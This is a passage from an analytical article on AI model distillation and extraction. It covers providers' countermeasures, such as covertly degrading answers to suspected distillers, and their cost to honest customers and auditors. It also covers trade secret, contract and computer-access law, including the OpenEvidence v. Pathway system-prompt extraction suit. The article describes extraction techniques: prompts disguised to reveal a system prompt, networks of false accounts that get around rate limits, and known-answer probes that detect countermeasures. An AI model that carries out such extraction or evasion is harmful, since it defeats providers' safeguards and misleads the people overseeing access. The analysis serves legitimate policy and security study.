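Companies that share information can notice a campaign that looks small to each of them. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and says that partners who saw the same actors helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are cooperating in this way. But a mistaken indicator could lock an honest customer out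 of several services at once.

All of these measures make access harder for some users. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse and must balance prevention with easy access to their products.

### Secretly worse answers for suspects

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that a campaign produces less useful training data. According to the security news site CyberInsider, the agencies suggest reducing the depth of reasoning or routing suspicious requests to a less capable model, but only for activity that providers identify with high confidence.

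Giving extractors slightly worse answers has an advantage over banning them, because they may spend weeks training on those answers, whereas a banned extractor knows at once that it has to open new accounts. A provider could also do this with its existing small model, without developing a new sampling method.

Secrecy also makes the method dangerous for honest customers. Someone who loses an account can complain, switch to another provider or prove who they are, but a customer whose requests quietly go to a weaker model may notice only that the answers have become less reliable. Meanwhile, they may still be using those answers for code or legal work, and possibly paying the flagship model's price. The detector in the example above would do this to about 10,000 honest customers, along with 99 extractors.

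The agencies' restriction to high-confidence cases would reduce that number, but confidence depends on how common extractors are as well as on the detector. The signs that the agencies tell providers to watch for, such as heavy use relative to the subscription price and new accounts that reach their limits immediately, also have innocent explanations. A startup launching a product or a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight could match both.

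Professional extractors may be better at noticing the change than honest customers. The advisory describes quality checks that Chinese companies use to detect countermeasures. An extractor can send questions with known answers through several accounts and drop any account whose scores fall. Few honest customers have a second account or test questions to check against.

### What outside testers lose

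Auditors do have such questions, and their work can look much like extraction. Nikolić's size estimates took 123,000 near-identical prompts per model. Gu and colleagues sent long strings of random letters from several accounts to find shared caches. Traffic detection relies only on the queries, which don't show that a researcher wrote them.

Some audits check whether an API serves the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared answers from each endpoint with answers from the weights Meta had released, using the same MMD statistic as the June detector but applying it to the answers. Eleven of the endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the released weights. A provider might cause such a difference by compressing the model to save money, changing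 its settings or substituting another model.

The test needs no logprobs and, on average, only about ten samples per prompt, so some such checks are still possible without logprobs. But it needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. With a closed model, outsiders can compare new answers only with older ones from the same API, and the provider must keep a fixed version available for this to work. If the model changes every few weeks, an auditor can't tell a legitimate update from a quiet downgrade.

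Antidistillation sampling changes the distribution of answers, so this test could report a substitution even when the right model is running. The method from Diao and colleagues preserves the distribution within one account, but it would spoil an audit that pools answers from several accounts as if they were independent. Secret downgrades do the most damage. If a provider mistakes a safety researcher for an extractor and sends their requests to a weaker model, the researcher may publish results about a model that most customers never use.

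Audits through an ordinary API were already limited before these defences. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that querying a model and reading its answers can miss rare failures and give little insight into their causes. With access to the weights and internal activations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine parts of the model separately and test which behaviours fine-tuning brings back. They also call for access to documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

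Such access would make extraction much easier, so Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could analyse the weights through a controlled interface that prevents downloading, or work on the company's premises.

A more modest proposal would protect researchers who use the ordinary API. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith and follow disclosure rules. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggest that independent parties help decide who qualifies and that suspended researchers be able to appeal.

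Vetting has become harder since then, because extractors have used special access programmes too. In February 2026, Anthropic said that fraudulent accounts were most commonly set up through security research programmes, educational accounts and startup organizations, and it tightened verification for all three. None of the three main recommendations in the US advisory protects researchers whose traffic resembles an extraction campaign. A university team with a long record can probably pass a stricter identity check, but independent researchers, including some whose findings appear in earlier sections, may find it much harder.

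## Whether extraction through an API is theft of a trade secret

A provider can close an extractor's accounts, but it may also want compensation or a court order. In the United States, the obvious claim is misappropriation of a trade secret under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Congress passed that law before anyone sold language models through an API, and judges have barely begun to apply it to these models.

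### The legal test

Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner of an alleged trade secret has to prove four things, and a public API makes each of them harder to prove.

| What the owner has to show | What a defendant can reply |
|---|---|
| Competitors don't know the information and can't easily find it by proper means | Anyone with an account can query the model |
| The information is valuable because it is secret | One answer or design fact is worth little |
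| The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret | The owner's own server sent it out |
| The defendant acquired, used or disclosed it through improper means | The defendant sent requests and the server answered them |

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". A company may therefore buy a competitor's coffee machine, take it apart and copy any mechanism that isn't patented. An API customer also pays for access and studies the outputs, but never possesses the model and has usually agreed to terms that restrict such study.

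Reverse engineering can help a defendant in two ways. Information was never a trade secret if honest competitors could easily have worked it out. If working it out took great skill, it may be a trade secret, but a defendant who worked it out honestly hasn't misappropriated it. A defendant who lied to get access can't rely on what an honest competitor might have done. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136*, it is no defence that someone could have discovered the secret by reverse engineering.

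*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls it an open question whether breaking a provider's terms of service turns reverse engineering into improper means. The statute's definition of improper means includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but a ban on training competing models doesn't require customers to keep the model's answers secret. Using false names or borrowed credentials fits the definition more easily, as misrepresentation.

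### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

The best-known test case concerned a chatbot's standing instructions, or system prompt. OpenEvidence runs a medical chatbot for doctors. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Mullie registered with the identification number of a Florida medical professional. This gave Mullie unlimited use of the chatbot, while the general public could ask two questions a week. According to the complaint, in November 2024 Mullie sent dozens of messages designed to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, some disguised as medical questions.

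OpenEvidence said that only a handful of employees could see the prompt, that staff signed confidentiality agreements, and that it had trained the model to resist requests for the prompt. It sued for misappropriation of trade secrets, unauthorized computer access, circumvention of copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition. It accepted that companies may test each other's products, comparing this to buying and tasting a rival's soda. But it argued that extracting the prompt was like sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. A soda maker may also analyse a rival's soda in a laboratory to work out the recipe, however, and Pathway's queries could be compared to that as easily as to a break-in.

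Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) made two main arguments against the trade secret claim. The first was that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "brain" and a "crown jewel" but had not identified what in it was secret, even in a sealed filing. Pathway noted that Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The second was that Pathway had obtained nothing from the incident, a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway added that Mullie, a licensed doctor in Canada, had used a real name and email address, and that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a physician to open a Pathway account.

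The second argument looks strong because the complaint described only attempts in detail and alleged success "on information and belief", meaning OpenEvidence suspected it but couldn't yet prove it. Even if the attempts failed, the Act lets courts issue orders against threatened misappropriation, and the related criminal law covers attempts. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that Pathway also defended its queries as lawful reverse engineering, but Pathway's arguments on the trade secret claim didn't rely on that defense.

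The court never decided the question. Doximity, another medical technology company that OpenEvidence was suing, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. In October, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. It planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

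In that case, the defendants argued that the system prompt wasn't secret because anyone could ask the chatbot for it. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret and copyright claims, as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. Its contract claim survived a motion to dismiss. The companies then settled, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (October 2026).

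A third OpenEvidence suit alleged something closer to distillation. It accused Veracity-Health of asking OpenEvidence's model over 600 carefully chosen questions to build an imitation of it. OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not for misappropriation of trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because any user could observe the model's answers. The parties settled in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). OpenEvidence's lawyers evidently preferred to rely on its terms of use, though a plaintiff's choice of claims doesn't establish what the law is.

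Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, considers what would happen if courts treated prompt extraction as reverse engineering. Some companies might invest less in new models, but others would strengthen their defences, which would make extraction harder and make it easier to convince a court that the prompt was a protected secret.

### Forty-three million insurance quotes

Courts have gone further in a dispute over scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. Compulife maintained a database of life insurance rates and let the public look up quotes on its website. Competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days.

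In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit agreed with a lower court that Compulife's database of quotes was a trade secret, even though each quote was public. But it set aside the lower court's decision to reject Compulife's claim. The appeals court held that looking up quotes by hand would hardly ever be improper, while using a bot to collect more quotes than any person could collect by hand might be. It compared the bot to aerial photography, which can be an improper way to learn a secret that is visible only from above. Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020) described the decision as potentially important for scraping.

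The lower court then found that the defendants had misappropriated the database, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2024. According to Proskauer's *Court Rules that Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024), the appeals court focused on how much of the database the defendants had taken and didn't accept the fact that the site was public as an excuse.

Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to adversarial distillation. I'm less sure, because Compulife had implicitly invited people to use its site at human speed, whereas an API is meant for programs, and honest customers send millions of requests. A provider would have a better argument if the extractor had used many accounts to get around a rate limit.

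The other difference is that Compulife's competitors used a bot to copy part of an existing database. A language model generates each answer on request, and a student model trained on those answers has different weights from the teacher's. The Eleventh Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

### A width, a set of answers and a hidden trace

A model's width would make a weak trade secret claim. OpenAI could argue that ada's width wasn't easy to find until researchers invented their $1 method, but that method was clearly reverse engineering. OpenAI would also struggle to prove that the number had much economic value. The widths of ada and babbage are no longer secret, because the researchers published them. The widths of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they withheld, might still qualify as trade secrets.

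A single answer can't be the provider's secret, because the provider sends it to a customer who may publish it. A large set of outputs is a harder case. The provider would have to argue that millions of answers together form a secret compilation, or that they reveal something secret about the model. Under the second theory, which Beck Reed Riden describes, the secret is what the model learned through expensive training, and the owner has released it only through controlled access. But every user can observe the model's skills, and a court would want a more precise description of the secret, as Pathway demanded of OpenEvidence.

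The provider would also have to prove how the rival used the answers. The rival could claim that it used them only to check its own model, which also requires many structured queries. In a 2026 trial, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. A provider can't tell the two uses apart from its server logs. If the rival used fake accounts, that would help the provider show improper means, but the provider would still need to identify a secret that the rival had acquired.

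Hidden reasoning is the strongest candidate for a trade secret of the three. Providers can point to encryption, summaries and refusal training as reasonable measures to keep it secret, and OpenAI can cite its own distillation tests as evidence that the traces are valuable. A distiller who used false accounts to extract the reasoning would have trouble arguing that this was ordinary product testing.

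The defendant's best argument would be that the provider didn't take reasonable security measures, because it left a reported flaw open. About a month before large-scale extraction began, Green had told OpenAI that its encrypted blocks were portable. The provider could reply that the law doesn't require perfect security and that it fixed the flaw after a more serious report. A customer who extracted the reasoning behind their own request might add that they had paid for those tokens.

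The definition of improper means contains no exception for security research, which makes a provider's promise not to sue good-faith researchers more valuable.

### Contract, computer-access law and copyright

A provider can sue for breach of its terms without proving that it had a trade secret, as long as it shows that the customer agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the provider suffered a loss. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models".

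Pathway argued that it had no contract with OpenEvidence, because visitors could use the chatbot without clicking to accept the terms. That argument is weaker when the user has registered, as Mullie did, and API customers normally have to register. Steptoe advises companies to require users to click to accept the terms, and to explicitly forbid extraction.

Loss is harder to prove when the extractor has paid for every token. The provider might claim damages for sales lost to the copy, but it would need evidence that the copied answers caused those losses. A contract also binds only those who agree to it. A developer who finds the provider's answers in a public dataset may never have accepted the provider's terms, and a reseller in another country may be hard to sue.

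The main US computer-access law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court seriously doubted that the Act covered scraping public profiles, even after LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The Act would therefore be hard to use against a paying API customer who trains a forbidden model on the answers.

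A banned distiller who returns under a false name is in a weaker position, because an API requires an account and the provider has withdrawn permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that Power Ventures had violated it by continuing to access the site after Facebook told it to stop. The provider also has to show a qualifying loss of at least $5,000. OpenEvidence included the cost of investigating and blocking Pathway's accounts, but Pathway replied that only harm to computer systems or data counts.

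Copyright offers providers little protection for their models' outputs. US law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that a model writes on its own has no copyright. If a model reproduces a novel, the copyright still belongs to the novelist or publisher. A system prompt written by a person may have copyright, but that protects only its wording, not the ideas behind it.

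A related US law prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Pathway Medical cited a 2024 Copyright Office report that found this law didn't prevent researchers from using adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Patents could cover functions that outsiders can observe, but courts have rejected patents on generic machine-learning steps as abstract ideas.

### Reverse engineering in the European Union

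The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive defines a trade secret similarly, requiring secrecy, commercial value and reasonable protective steps. It expressly allows people to learn a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public, or of one they lawfully possess if they have no valid legal duty to limit what they learn.

The directive's introductory text adds that a contract can restrict reverse engineering, so terms of service have a clearer role than under the US Act, which doesn't mention them. The text also says that other laws may limit such contracts. EU software law, for example, overrides terms that stop a lawful user of a program from observing and testing how it works. But this protection covers people entitled to use a copy of the program, and an API customer has no copy of the model.

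It is unclear whether a model on a remote server counts as a product available to the public under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. If it does, calculating the model's width from ordinary responses looks lawful, at least if no valid contract forbids it. The directive also prohibits acquiring secrets through conduct contrary to honest commercial practices, which could cover using a network of false accounts. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so they can't keep all of that information secret.

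### The US government's response

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". The office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to The Next Web, the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold distillers accountable.

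| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Issued in April | A policy for federal agencies that creates no new crime or right to sue |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Passed a House committee in April, not yet law in mid-November | None unless enacted; would authorize sanctions |
| Bill on federal guidance against distillation | Reported in October | None unless enacted; would produce guidance |
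| Entity List restrictions | None over distillation by mid-October | Would restrict exports of US technology to listed companies |

The think tank IAPS argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that NSTM-4 needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on distillers' access to advanced chips. Without a new statute, a company that wants compensation still has to rely on the claims described above.

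H.R. 8283 would go further by requiring government assessments of extraction attacks and a public list of those responsible, and by authorizing sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. How much time the bill would gain depends on how much distillation helps Chinese companies, which nobody has measured publicly.

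A list with penalties attached would also need better evidence than the September advisory, which contains impossible dates. The bipartisan October bill, described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), would have the federal standards agency NIST develop guidance. That carries less risk of punishing the wrong company than a list would, but guidance alone wouldn't deter a distiller abroad.

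The Commerce Department can already restrict exports to foreign companies by placing them on the Entity List. It had not done so over distillation by October 15, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A listing could make chips harder to obtain, but it couldn't take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

A public list could also affect American companies that build on those models. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, someone who uses a secret that another person stole can be liable if they knew or had reason to know about the theft. A startup that downloaded an open-weight model might reasonably say it did not know how the developer trained it. That would be harder to argue if the government had named the developer as a distiller, but the provider would still have to prove that the model contained its trade secret.
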